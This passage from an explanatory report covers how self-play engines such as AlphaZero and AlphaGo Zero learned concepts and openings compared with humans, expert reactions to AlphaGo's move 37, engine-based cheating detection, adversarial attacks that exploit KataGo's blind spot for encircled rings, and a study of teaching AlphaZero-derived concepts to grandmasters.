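Here c is the list of concept values, w contains one weight for each concept, and b is a constant. The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, the same range as v. The weights for each checkpoint are those that gave the smallest average difference between v̂ and v over 100,000 positions from human games. A large weight means that AlphaZero's evaluation changes a lot when the concept's value changes.

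In the first version, c contained only the differences between the two sides in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. If the weight is 0.2 for a pawn and 1.8 for a queen, a queen is worth nine pawns, and the predicted evaluation is 0.20 for a player who is a pawn ahead and 0.95 for one a queen ahead. After about 128,000 of the million training steps, the pieces' values relative to a pawn came close to those in chess textbooks.

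This agreement probably reflects the nature of chess more than that of people, because the textbook values and self-play training both estimate how much each piece helps to win. The timing, 128,000 steps into training, may partly reflect the training schedule, which made each update to the weights ten times smaller from step 100,000.

The second version used six scores from Stockfish's handwritten formula, scaled so that their weights were comparable. The 2021 preprint and the 2022 journal article differ on when they appeared.

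| Concept | 2021 preprint | 2022 journal article |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Counts from 16,000 steps | Detectable at 2,000 steps |
| King safety, threats, mobility | Count from 32,000 steps | Detectable after 8,000 steps, with a large rise from 32,000 |
| Space | Appears late, with a low weight | Detectable at 2,000 steps |
| Imbalance | Negligible | Small weight at 32,000 steps, then about zero |

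"Detectable" means that the weight differed from zero by more than chance would explain. For the journal article, McGrath and colleagues combined three training runs. In both versions, material comes before king safety, threats and mobility, so that part of the order is fairly secure, but the position of space (control of safe squares near the centre) is uncertain.

A ChessBase article about the work of McGrath and colleagues calls this order surprisingly human-like, because people also begin by counting pieces and learn subtler ideas later. The comparison is reasonable, but the researchers measured the order only in AlphaZero and did not fit the same formula to the judgements of human learners. Beginners also usually count pieces because someone has told them what the pieces are worth, while AlphaZero had to work this out from the results of its games.

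Self-play probably discovers the value of material before king safety because extra material helps at almost any level of play. A side with an extra queen will win more often even if both sides move nearly at random, so even the earliest self-play games provide evidence that material matters. An exposed king leads to a loss only if the opponent knows how to attack it. McGrath and colleagues did not test this explanation.

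The network may also learn king safety earlier than the regression indicates. Stockfish's formula for king safety is crude and often overrates attacks, so a network could begin to evaluate attacks sensibly without its scores closely matching the formula's.

### The sudden appearance of standard openings

Chess has 20 legal first moves, and AlphaZero's untrained policy network gave each of them a probability of about 5%. The probabilities stayed roughly equal for 25,000 training steps. Over the next 30,000 or so, the network came to favour 1.e4 and 1.d4, which advance the king's pawn and the queen's pawn, respectively, by two squares. People have also played these first moves the most. The rise of 1.e4 took about 10,000 steps, or 1% of training.

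Black's replies changed just as quickly. Four standard replies to 1.e4 together had 20% of the probability at the start, the share expected if all 20 legal moves were equally likely, and about 80% by step 60,000. Some moves gained probability and then lost it within the same period. After both sides had advanced their king's pawns, the network briefly favoured two second moves for White, the knight move 2.Nf3 and the pawn move 2.d4, then dropped 2.d4 and kept 2.Nf3, the standard human choice.

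McGrath and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero learned openings when it did because it had just learned the value of material. A good opening leads to small advantages, which are of little use to a player who then gives pieces away. The timing fits, since AlphaZero did most of its learning about material between 10,000 and 30,000 steps. But timing alone can't show that learning the value of material made learning the openings possible. A better test would be to train a network that already has good piece values and see whether it finds the openings sooner.

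The researchers ruled out the possibility that the network learned openings late because training begins with a million positions from completely random games. The network gets through that many positions in fewer than 250 steps, and by step 25,000 the program had made 25 updates to the network that plays the games. The 25,000-step figure still depends on settings such as how often these updates happen.

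AlphaZero discovered a large part of human opening practice. Silver and colleagues found that during training it frequently played all 12 of the most popular human openings, each of which appears in more than 100,000 games in an online database. Random play would produce the shortest of these openings fairly often, but not the longer ones. It would reach the Ruy Lopez, which takes five particular moves, only about once in several million games.

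All of this happened early in training. In the run that Silver and colleagues described, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after about 300,000 steps. It therefore resembled a human learner mainly before it became the strongest chess player in the world.

### The first move in human history

McGrath and colleagues also compared AlphaZero's first moves with those in human games since the fifteenth century. They measured variety with entropy, which is low when a player nearly always makes the same choice and high when the choices are spread evenly over many options:

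H = −Σ p · log₂ p

The sum runs over the 20 possible first moves, and p is the probability of each. Entropy is zero bits for a player who always plays the same first move and log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits, for one who picks at random. The last column below converts each figure into the number of equally likely moves that would have the same entropy.

| First moves | Entropy in bits | Equally likely moves |
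|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero before training | 4.32 | 20 |
| AlphaZero after 1 million steps, three runs | 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02 | 7 to 8 |
| Human games, 1400 to 1800 | 0.33 | 1.3 |
| Top human games, end of the twentieth century | 1.87 | 3.7 |

AlphaZero started with every first move as an option and discarded most of them, while human players, as far as the records show, started with an overwhelming preference for 1.e4 and added alternatives. By the early twentieth century 1.d4 was slightly more popular, and more flexible first moves such as 1.c4 and 1.Nf3 became common later.

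Random noise in training raised AlphaZero's entropy, so the table doesn't show that the trained program favors about twice as wide a range of first moves as a modern grandmaster. To make its training games more varied, the program mixed noise into the policy network's probabilities before each search, with a weight of one quarter. The network then learned from those searches, so it kept some probability on every first move, however poor. A little randomness raises entropy a great deal. A player who chose evenly among four good moves would have an entropy of 2 bits. If that player picked a first move completely at random one time in five, the entropy would rise to about 2.95 bits, within AlphaZero's range.

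The early human figure is also uncertain because it comes from only 135 games over four centuries, the oldest played in Valencia in 1475. By comparison, the sample for 1850 to 1900 has 9,615 games. For the years after 1970, the researchers chose games by the highest-rated players, so the samples differ in who was playing as well as when.

The opposite directions of change are harder to dismiss than the levels, but they follow partly from the starting points. A random network has the highest possible entropy, so its entropy can only fall. Recorded chess history doesn't start with random play, because the people whose games survive already knew how to play and shared a favourite first move. McGrath and colleagues say the reason for the difference is unclear. They suggest that people and networks may really learn differently, or that the records show the collective knowledge of fairly expert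 players, while AlphaZero's history includes games from the start of its training.

The variety of openings across the human population could grow even if each player narrows their choices with experience, because different players settle on different favourites. Following individual beginners from their first games would be a fairer comparison with one network's training.

### Four answers to the Ruy Lopez

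Training AlphaZero several times from different random weights shows how much the course of its learning depends on chance. McGrath and colleagues looked at the Ruy Lopez, in which White brings out the king's knight and then the king's bishop. Black's two main replies are the traditional pawn move 3...a6 and the knight move 3...Nf6, known as the Berlin defence.

| Training run | Berlin defence | 3...a6 |
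|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 89.2% |
| 2 | 92.8% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| 4 | 7.7% | 85.8% |

Human players long thought the Berlin defence slightly worse than the traditional move. Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007 and a co-author of the study, championed it at the highest level, and it has since become fashionable. Many experts now consider the two moves equally good. One AlphaZero run adopted the Berlin defence after only about 100,000 training steps, but two of the four runs settled on the traditional move. The first run alone is therefore not enough to conclude that self-play quickly finds what people took centuries to appreciate.

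Each network strongly preferred one of the two answers, although they are about equally good. This may be because each network learns from searches guided by its own preferences, so a small early lead could grow until one move has nearly all the probability. McGrath and colleagues did not investigate whether this happened.

These results also affect how to interpret move-matching. A network from run 2 would match none of the humans who played 3...a6 and one from run 1 would match nearly all of them, but neither would be more human in any interesting sense. Averaging over many positions should cancel out most of this luck, but a single training run isn't enough to measure how much remains.

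Concept learning varied far less between runs. Probes gave very similar results in a second run, and the order in which the engine learned material and king safety held when the researchers combined three runs. The broad order therefore seems to come from the game and the training method, though chance can determine the choice between equally good moves.

### Kramnik's reading of the checkpoints

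Kramnik also studied games between successive checkpoints from early in training. He received 100 games for each pairing and described the differences before he saw the study's other results.

| Pairing, in training steps | Result for the later version | Main difference, according to Kramnik |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 and 32,000 | 100 wins | The earlier version misjudged material in complex positions and lost pieces in bad exchanges |
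| 32,000 and 64,000 | 79 wins, 20 draws, 1 loss | The earlier version underestimated attacks on its king and overestimated its own attacks |
| 64,000 and 128,000 | 52 wins, 20 draws, 8 losses | The later version judged much better which attacks would succeed, and could accept a sacrifice and defend |

(The published figures for the last pairing add up to only 80 games, so they probably contain an error.)

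His account agrees with the regression that material came first, followed by king safety. It is useful support because it relies on how the games went, not on Stockfish's formula. But it is one reader's opinion, and a chess player might expect to find these ideas in the order people learn them.

Kramnik remarked that AlphaZero seemed to learn tactics before positional play. Tactics are short sequences of forcing moves that win material or give checkmate. Positional play aims at advantages that may take many moves to matter, such as better squares for the pieces.

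McGrath and colleagues propose that search depth explains this. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move during training. If it considered 20 replies at every turn, 800 simulations would not cover even three moves ahead, counting both sides' moves. If it considered only three replies, they would cover six moves. As the policy network learned to discard poor moves, the search could therefore look further ahead and begin to find the benefits of positional play. This explanation is sensible, but the researchers did not measure search depth at different checkpoints.

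To test whether the gains from training were larger in tactical positions, Kramnik chose ten tactical openings and ten positional ones, all roughly equal for both sides, and the checkpoints played 100 games from each.

| Pairing and type of opening | Later version won | Drawn | Later version lost | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 and 64,000, tactical | 82.3% | 13.6% | 4.1% | 365 |
| 32,000 and 64,000, positional | 76.6% | 22.2% | 1.2% | 343 |
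| 64,000 and 128,000, tactical | 53.7% | 33.8% | 12.5% | 152 |
| 64,000 and 128,000, positional | 37.8% | 58.4% | 3.8% | 123 |

The gains were only 22 and 29 points larger in the tactical openings. If all the games were independent, these differences would have standard errors of about 18 and 12 points. The real uncertainty is greater because each set contained only ten openings. McGrath and colleagues call the result circumstantial evidence.

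Draws weaken it further. Positional openings produce more draws, and, as Silver and colleagues point out, frequent draws compress the Elo scale. Excluding draws, the later version did better in the positional openings than in the tactical ones. It won 98% of those games against 95% in the first pairing, and 91% against 81% in the second.

Even a clear difference in gains would not have shown which skill came first, because the skill that improves more between two checkpoints may have started further behind. Kramnik could still be right about the order, but his impression of the games is better evidence for it than the match results.

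### Captures, corners and ladders in Go

For Go, the evidence is Silver and colleagues' description of AlphaGo Zero's three-day training run, which includes games from three stages. After 3 hours, the program focused greedily on capturing stones, much like a human beginner. After 19 hours, its play showed the basics of influence, territory and life and death (whether a group of stones can avoid capture). By 70 hours, its games were balanced, with several battles at once.

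The early stage in Go resembles that in chess. Capturing stones, like capturing pieces, brings an immediate and visible gain, whereas influence over an empty part of the board brings a benefit much later. The same explanation could apply to chess and Go, but it is untested in both. Silver and colleagues chose these games as illustrations and did not measure greed or influence at every checkpoint.

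Go players have worked out many standard corner sequences, called joseki, that give both sides a fair result. The researchers recorded when five joseki common in professional play first occurred in the training games, and how often the program played them afterwards. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, describes the later discoveries as more difficult, with looser arrangements of stones.

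A second list tracked the corner sequences the program played most often. At 10 hours the most frequent one included a weak move. At 47 hours it was a form of the 3-3 invasion, in which a player enters the opponent's corner at the point three lines from each edge. Professionals often play this sequence too, but AlphaGo Zero later found a new variation and played that more often. It eventually favoured several previously unknown variations.

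This is a clear example of self-play reaching human practice and then going beyond it, but it concerns only a small part of the game. In ELF OpenGo, the overall rate of agreement with professional moves levelled off during training and did not fall, so a program can abandon particular human sequences without matching professional play less often overall. The AlphaGo Zero timeline comes from a single run, and given what happened with the Ruy Lopez, another run might have preferred different corner sequences.

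Ladders are the main exception to the human order. In a ladder, one player threatens to capture some stones, the other extends them to escape, and the first player threatens them again, in a chase that runs diagonally across the board. If the chase reaches the edge, the fleeing stones die, but a friendly stone in their path can save them. Beginners learn this almost at once, but Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero understood ladders only "much later in training". They give no date or test result, so how late is unknown.

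People find ladders easy because every step repeats the last one. A player who has learned the pattern can follow the diagonal by eye and look for a stone in the way. AlphaGo Zero had no such rule. It could find the outcome by searching the whole chase, which may last dozens of moves, or its network could learn to relate stones on opposite sides of the board. Early in training, the search was too unfocused to follow one line that far. Weak players also rarely complete a long ladder correctly, so the training games would have contained few examples of how one ends. These explanations fit the way the program learns, but Silver and colleagues did not test them.

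ELF OpenGo had the same difficulty. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) notes that it often mishandled ladders, although it was superhuman overall. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), KataGo's designers gave its network an extra input that marks stones an opponent can capture in a ladder. KataGo therefore can't show whether a newer program would learn ladders sooner on its own.

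### Hex and the role of search

Self-play does not always produce a human-like order. Lovering and colleagues found no obvious order in Hex. Patterns of different complexity developed in parallel, and most of the improvement began about halfway through training. The contrast with chess may be smaller than it looks, because all nine of their patterns concern whether pieces can connect, while material and king safety in chess are much less alike.

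In one respect, the Hex program plainly learned differently from a person. It began to do better on tests of the patterns before its network showed any sign of learning which cells touch each other, whereas a person sees this before learning anything else about the game. The network received no information about which cells touch, so it had to learn the layout of the board. The researchers tracked this by comparing the numbers that the first layer assigned to each cell. The numbers for neighbouring cells gradually became more similar, and by the fifteenth of 20 checkpoints each cell's closest matches were nearly always its real neighbours.

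The Hex program used the patterns with search before its policy network used them alone. It could do this because its search applies the rules of Hex directly. The search can try a move, follow the replies and find that two groups connect, even if the network has no useful representation of the board. This result gives the role of search more direct support than any other explanation for the order of learning.

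If the same is true in chess, the dates from AlphaZero's network are probably too late for the program as a whole. The regression and the opening probabilities both describe the network without search, and the full program may have protected its king or chosen a sound opening before the network learned to do so by itself.

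## Engine moves and engine mistakes that experts call unhuman

AlphaGo played the engine move that experts most often call unhuman in March 2016, during its 4–1 win over Lee Sedol in Seoul. The move, the 37th of the second game, baffled the professionals commenting on it, even though AlphaGo had first learned from human games.

### Move 37

Lee, playing White, had just placed a stone on the fourth line from the right edge to claim territory there. AlphaGo replied on the fifth line with a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally against an opponent's stone on the side nearer the centre. Territory is easier to surround near the edges, and a shoulder hit so far from the edge seems to give the opponent too much of it. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, a draft blog post written during the match, records a first impression that this was a beginner's move that would let White secure the whole right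 side.

According to the same post, Michael Redmond, a top-ranked professional commenting in English, thought someone had relayed the move incorrectly. He suggested a "more normal move" lower down, to support Black's stones in the corner. Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo* quotes a commentator who checked his screens for an error and then said, "I think we're seeing an original move." Fan Hui, the European champion AlphaGo beat in 2015, says there that the move "goes against all conventional teaching". During the match he told *Wired* that it was beautiful and not a human move.

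Lee took more than 12 minutes to answer and went on to lose (Dean, 2026, *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*). He said he had thought AlphaGo was based on probability calculation until he saw this move: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

AlphaGo had already departed from professional habit in that game before move 37. Kierulf (2016), in *AlphaGo Don't Care*, points out that at move 13 it left the bottom of the board, where professionals always extend first, and at move 15 it made a threat that they usually save for much later. In Kierulf's view, the shoulder hit at move 37 made these earlier moves work.

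People disagree about how much the move mattered. In *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), a tenth-anniversary essay, DeepMind co-founder Hassabis calls it decisive because the stone was in exactly the right place about a hundred moves later. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* cites an expert commentary in which Lee was ahead for several stretches after the move. Lee himself said he never felt he was leading, according to the British Go Association's *AlphaGo makes it two in a row!* (2016).

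KataGo, which learned Go without human games, provides better evidence that the move was good. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo would have made one other exchange first and then played the same move. This evidence doesn't depend on who won the game, and it makes the move unlikely to be a quirk of one program.

### One in ten thousand

Just after the match, Google wrote that its data gave move 37 a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human. Fan attributes the number to AlphaGo's own calculations. AlphaGo could produce such an estimate because its policy network had first learned to predict human moves. IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025) restates this as only one in 10,000 players choosing the move, but the figure is a network's prediction for a single position, and nobody surveyed players.

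A probability this small is hard to check, because researchers would need to collect many moves that the network gave a probability of about 1 in 10,000 and count how often people played them. Google's post mentions no such test.

People also play moves this improbable more often than once in 10,000 moves. Suppose that in a typical position the network gives 100 of the legal moves a probability of 1 in 10,000 each. If those estimates are right, players will choose one of the 100 about 1% of the time, or about twice in a game of 200 moves. Most such moves will be bad, so move 37 was remarkable for being strong as well as improbable.

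Google says AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. It gives the same odds for Lee Sedol's move 78 in the fourth game, three days later, which led to his only win. A probability of 1 in 10,000 therefore can't distinguish human play from machine play, even within this one match.

Fan attributes move 37 to AlphaGo's freedom from human tradition, because it "learns the game for itself". That explanation fits AlphaGo Zero better than the 2016 program, which included a model of human play. That model rated move 37 as very unlikely, but the rest of the program chose it anyway. David Silver, who led the research, said that AlphaGo "went beyond its human guide".

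The move shows that starting from human games doesn't limit a program to human moves once it trains and searches to win. It gives no evidence about whether a program that starts from random play ends up playing less like people.

### Human or alien?

The AlphaGo of 2015 struck players as fairly human. Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo* notes that its openings against Fan looked familiar and used well-established corner sequences. Fan told *Nature*, in an interview in Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*, that he might have thought AlphaGo was a strong but slightly strange person if nobody had told him it was a computer. After the first game against Lee, played the day before move 37, the Korean commentator Kim Sung-ryong said that AlphaGo "played like a human professional player, but with the emotional element carved out" (Chouard, 2016, *AI Computer Wins First Match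 against Master Go Champion*).

Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, lost to a later version of AlphaGo in May 2017. He said the program had still been quite humanlike a year earlier but had become "like a god of Go".

Andy Okun and Andrew Jackson of the American Go Association wrote in *Nature* in 2017 that AlphaGo Zero's openings and endgames had converged on human ones. Some of its middlegame judgements mystified them, but they felt as though they were watching a strong human rather than a computer calculating.

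Opinions of AlphaZero's chess are just as divided. Hassabis said in 2017 that it played in a third, "almost alien" way, unlike either a human or a program. Kasparov saw something of his own style in its play. Matthew Sadler, an English grandmaster who co-wrote a book about its games, compared studying them to discovering the secret notebooks of a great player of the past.

These verdicts don't match how the programs learned. Ke placed his opponent beyond humans, though it descended from the AlphaGo that had started from human games, while Okun and Jackson recognised much of the play of AlphaGo Zero, which had started from random moves. The experts may also have been judging different things, since a program can make individual moves nobody expects in pursuit of a plan any grandmaster would understand, such as giving up a pawn for an attack.

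### How far to trust the commentary

Chess players who called AlphaZero human were partly comparing it with older engines. They had spent two decades with programs that combined a handwritten formula with enormous amounts of calculation, so an engine that sacrificed material for long-term pressure seemed human by contrast. The move-matching results give this impression some support, since the strongest Leela chose the human move somewhat more often than Stockfish did, though Stockfish is a low standard for humanlike play. Go players had no earlier superhuman engine to compare AlphaGo with, which may be one reason they more often used words like "god".

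Commentators also pay most attention to the strangest moves. In *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo*, a commentary on one of the program's games against itself, Fan begins with White's 20th move and assures the reader that it "is no misprint". Fan also notes that AlphaGo favored the Chinese opening, a standard human choice. Two leading professionals, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang, told Fan that an early exchange in the game was unusual but lost nothing. Readers will probably remember the strange move and forget the ordinary ones, whereas move-matching counts all moves equally.

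Hindsight also affects these verdicts. Conn (2016) reports in *The Human Dethroning Continues* that many commentators suspected AlphaGo's surprising moves in the second game were errors, but the moves later turned out to help it. If Lee had won, the commentators might have kept their first opinion. They were not in a good position to judge during play. Near the end of the first game, Redmond still called it "very close", while Hassabis, who had access to AlphaGo's evaluation, already knew AlphaGo was winning. Experts who can't tell which side is ahead can reliably identify unusual moves, but they can't reliably judge whether those moves are brilliant.

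Nearly all of these experts knew which player was the computer. Experts in Diplomacy judged Diplodocus without knowing which games it had played, and a similar test in Go would be more informative. The closest thing to such a test came around the start of 2017, when DeepMind had AlphaGo play anonymously on Go servers. It won 60 games in a row against strong players, including many top professionals. Players soon suspected it was a program, but that record would have aroused suspicion even if the moves had looked human.

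An engine's reputation can also change how people read its moves, including ones that might look careless if a person played them. According to Yangcheng Evening News' *Korean Player Shin Jin-seo Defeats the AI KataGo!* (2026), when an engine starts a fight or leaves a weak group undefended, a human opponent assumes that it has already worked out the consequences.

### Human play has changed

Expert opinion is also a problematic measure because the experts have been learning from the engines. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim and colleagues studied 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They used an engine to estimate the player's chance of winning after each move, and compared it with the chance after the engine's own choice.

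The quality of professional decisions changed little for decades, then improved after superhuman programs appeared. Professionals also began to play more moves that had not appeared before in the same sequence, and these new moves became more closely associated with good decisions. Shin and colleagues suggest that the engines encouraged players to break with traditional strategies and explore.

Because an engine did the scoring, the results can't fully separate better play from more engine-like play. This limitation is less serious because modern engines are much stronger than any human, so their evaluations are probably the best available. The timing also doesn't prove that engines caused the improvement, though it is hard to think of another change in those years that would have had such an effect.

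Lee takes a similar view of his profession. In September 2026 he compared the gap in skill between himself and Shin Jin-seo, the current world number one, to that between heaven and earth. He added that Go had shown how quickly people's abilities rise as they learn from AI (Jang, 2026, *The More We Use AI, the More New "Human Moves" Appear*). However, in Seoul Shinmun's *Lee Sedol on the 10th Anniversary of the AlphaGo Match* (2026), Lee says the top players make the best use of AI and have pulled further ahead of the rest.

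The standard for "human play" therefore changes over time. Tian and colleagues compared ELF OpenGo with professional games from 2011 to 2015, before any professional could study with a superhuman engine. The same network, with its weights unchanged, would probably match today's professionals more often. A student might now copy from AlphaGo a move that Fan, in 2016, called impossible for an experienced human.

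### Unhuman moves as evidence of cheating

Cheating investigators need to separate human moves from engine moves, but they seldom rely on how strange a move looks. Ken Regan, a computer scientist who advises chess organisations, uses a player's rating to predict how often they would choose the engine's preferred move in the positions they faced, and how large their errors would be. He then calculates how much better the player did than predicted. A cheat caught this way has mostly played too well for their level, and need not have played any move that looks alien.

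Some moves that match an engine's choice are much stronger evidence of cheating than others. If 95% of players at some level would recapture a piece, and so would the engine, the recapture multiplies the odds of cheating by only about 1.05. If only 5% would find the engine's move, playing it multiplies the odds by about 20. Human-imitation models such as Maia can estimate these percentages, though with less certainty for rare moves, which are the most informative.

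The results also depend heavily on how often investigators expect an honest player to match the engine. In 2018, officials of a European online Go league ruled that a player had used the engine Leela, partly because 98% of his moves in the middle of one game were among Leela's top three choices. An appeals commission later cleared him. If a strong, honest player chooses one of the top three moves 80% of the time, and the moves are independent, the chance of at least 49 such moves in 50 is about 1 in 5,000. At 90%, the chance is about 1 in 30, so many innocent games would match that closely. As players learn from engines, honest players match them more often, and a high match rate becomes weaker evidence of cheating.

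### Beating KataGo by playing badly

Some engine mistakes are easier to call unhuman than these moves, because ordinary players can see what is wrong. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes the clearest examples, which came from training programs called adversaries to beat KataGo specifically rather than to play Go well.

The training resembled self-play, except that the adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's weights and had to make legal moves. The researchers trained it first against an early, weak KataGo checkpoint, then against stronger ones as it improved.

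The first adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules used in KataGo's training. These wins were close to a technicality, because most human players would consider the adversary's position lost. The researchers then changed KataGo so that it would pass only when passing was safe, and trained another adversary.

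The second attack exploits a real flaw in how KataGo evaluates positions. The adversary lets KataGo surround a small group of stones with a large ring, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late, and loses the whole ring. This adversary won all 1,048 games against the altered KataGo when KataGo played without search. At 4,096 visits (roughly, search simulations) per move, KataGo is already much stronger than any human, but it still lost about 96% of its games. Even with ten million visits per move, the standard KataGo lost 72%.

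The adversary loses to amateurs, who lose to professionals, who lose to KataGo, which loses to the adversary. No single scale of strength can describe this cycle. The Elo formula, for example, would rate the adversary about 600 points above KataGo because it won 97% of their games at one setting.

People can carry out the attack without a computer's help. The *Financial Times* reported in 2023 that Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program this way. The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs that the adversary had not trained against.

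A weaker player who knows KataGo's blind spot can do better from an even start than the best human, Shin Jin-seo, did by playing normally with a head start. In July 2026, Shin won a three-game match against KataGo 2–1 with a head start of two stones, worth about 18 points. He had five hours per game and KataGo had 20 seconds per move. Guancha's *Given Two Stones, the World's Top-Ranked Korean Player Beats AI* (2026) reports that he avoided fighting and protected his lead.

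### How the defences fared

KataGo's developer responded by starting some of its self-play training games from ring positions, at first 0.08% of them from December 2022 and later a few tenths of a percent. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two of their own in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by training new adversaries against each.

In their first defence, KataGo and an adversary took turns improving against each other for nine rounds.

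| KataGo version | New attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023, trained on ring positions | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023, trained on ring positions | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, trained on more such positions | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds against adversaries | Ring, from the final round's adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
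| After nine rounds against adversaries | Ring, from a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |

The defences helped. KataGo learned to beat the original adversary, and the newer ring attacks won less often against deep search. But the separately trained adversary in the last row defeated a defended version of KataGo using less than 5% of the compute that had gone into that version.

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, as if it could recapture. A rule against repeating earlier board positions forbids the recapture, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo trained under this rule, and its network receives an input marking the moves that the rule forbids.

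The new ring attacks differed from the old ones in details such as the size of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it. Tseng and colleagues say these differences are subtle to humans and hardly affect how difficult the attack is to stop, but KataGo had to learn each variation more or less separately. A person who understands why a ring can be captured doesn't need to see every ring shape, so KataGo evidently had not learned the general idea that an amateur learns.

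For the last defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's type of network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. Ring attacks also beat this program. This largely ruled out the network's design as the cause, so they suspect self-play. When an engine plays only itself, both sides misjudge the same positions. If both treat an endangered ring as safe, neither tries to capture it, and the results of the games never correct the error. This explanation is plausible, but they reached it by elimination and did not test it directly.

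### Rare positions and human blind spots

The usual measures of human likeness would not have revealed this weakness. If one in 10,000 test positions contained a ring, an engine that got all of them wrong would lose 0.01 percentage points of move-matching accuracy. A probe for whether a group is safe could likewise score very well on ordinary games while failing on rings. Agreement with people on typical positions is therefore weak evidence of agreement on unusual ones, particularly when an opponent can choose which positions arise.

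The adversaries' wins against KataGo don't show that engines have more blind spots than people. The adversaries played huge numbers of games against a copy of KataGo that could not learn from its defeats. Nobody can test a human this way, and a person would probably become suspicious after losing to the same trick twice. If a comparable search for human weaknesses were possible, it might find many.

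Strong human players also have blind spots, and psychologists have found some without an extensive search. In *Why good thoughts block better ones*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) gave strong chess players a position that contained both a well-known checkmating pattern and a shorter, less familiar checkmate. Many found the familiar solution and missed the shorter one. They said they were looking for something better, but eye tracking showed that they kept looking at the squares involved in their first idea.

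A whole community of experts can also share a mistake. Go professionals long believed that invading a corner at the 3-3 point early in the game gave the opponent too much influence over the rest of the board. Engines play this invasion routinely, and professionals now do too. Decades of games between strong humans did not correct the old belief, perhaps because both players held it. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play can leave mistakes uncorrected for the same reason.

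## Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Professional Go players seem to have learned more than the 3-3 invasion from engines. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues find in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) that professional games since 2016 also leave more of the board unsettled at once, as engine games do. People can therefore learn some of what engines discover just by watching them. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tested this more directly in chess in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023; revised in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*). They extracted ideas from AlphaZero's network that seemed to be new to people, then tried to teach them to four world champions.

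McGrath and colleagues' probes can find only concepts that someone has already defined. Schut and colleagues had to search for concepts that no one had defined in advance. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge, and required that one player could pass it to another and that it would help the second player choose moves.

### A concept as a direction

The researchers represented a concept as a vector v, with one number for each activation in a layer of the network. If z is the vector of that layer's activations for a position, v · z measures how strongly the position shows the concept. This method assumes, as linear probing does, that the layer represents concepts linearly.

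They wanted concepts that explain a plan several moves long, so they used AlphaZero's tree search, which produces a preferred line of play and many rejected ones. If a concept explains the preference, positions along the preferred line should show more of it:

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t up to T

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations t moves into the preferred and rejected lines, and T is the length of the line. Many vectors satisfy these conditions. The researchers chose the one with the smallest Σ|vᵢ|, which sets most of its entries to zero. When a plan is meant to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

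Suppose a layer has only three activations:

| | Preferred line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one move | (3, 2, 1) | (1, 1, 2) | (2, 1, −1) |
| After two moves | (4, 1, 3) | (2, 2, 2) | (2, −1, 1) |

A vector of zeros would satisfy the inequality as published, so the calculation needs a minimum difference between the lines. If that minimum is 1, the two conditions are 2v₁ + v₂ − v₃ ≥ 1 and 2v₁ − v₂ + v₃ ≥ 1. Adding them gives 4v₁ ≥ 2, so v₁ must be at least 0.5. The smallest solution is v = (0.5, 0, 0), which gives weight only to the first activation, the only one that was higher in the preferred line both times.

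A layer of AlphaZero's network can have 16,384 activations, so a vector can easily separate two lines of play by chance. To reduce this risk, the researchers added more rejected lines, which branch off from the preferred line at later moves. They also excluded pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally.

The researchers took starting positions from AlphaZero's games, choosing those in which two versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. They wanted to find ideas that AlphaZero learned late in training, because these were more likely to be complex and unfamiliar.

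### Keeping what another network could learn

For each candidate, the researchers collected prototypes, which are positions where the same v separates AlphaZero's preferred line from a rejected one. They then looked for a student network that could play chess but had not learned the concept, and chose the latest AlphaZero checkpoint whose top move matched the finished network's in fewer than 20% of the prototypes.

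They trained the student to reproduce the finished network's move probabilities on some of the prototypes, using KL divergence as the loss, and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

Students learned a concept faster from its prototypes than from random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they chose the finished network's move on unseen prototypes as often as checkpoints did after 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play training. Training on prototypes also improved the students' choices in random positions more than training on random positions did. The prototypes were evidently instructive in general, so a student could pass this test without having learned the specific concept.

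This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

### Keeping what looked new

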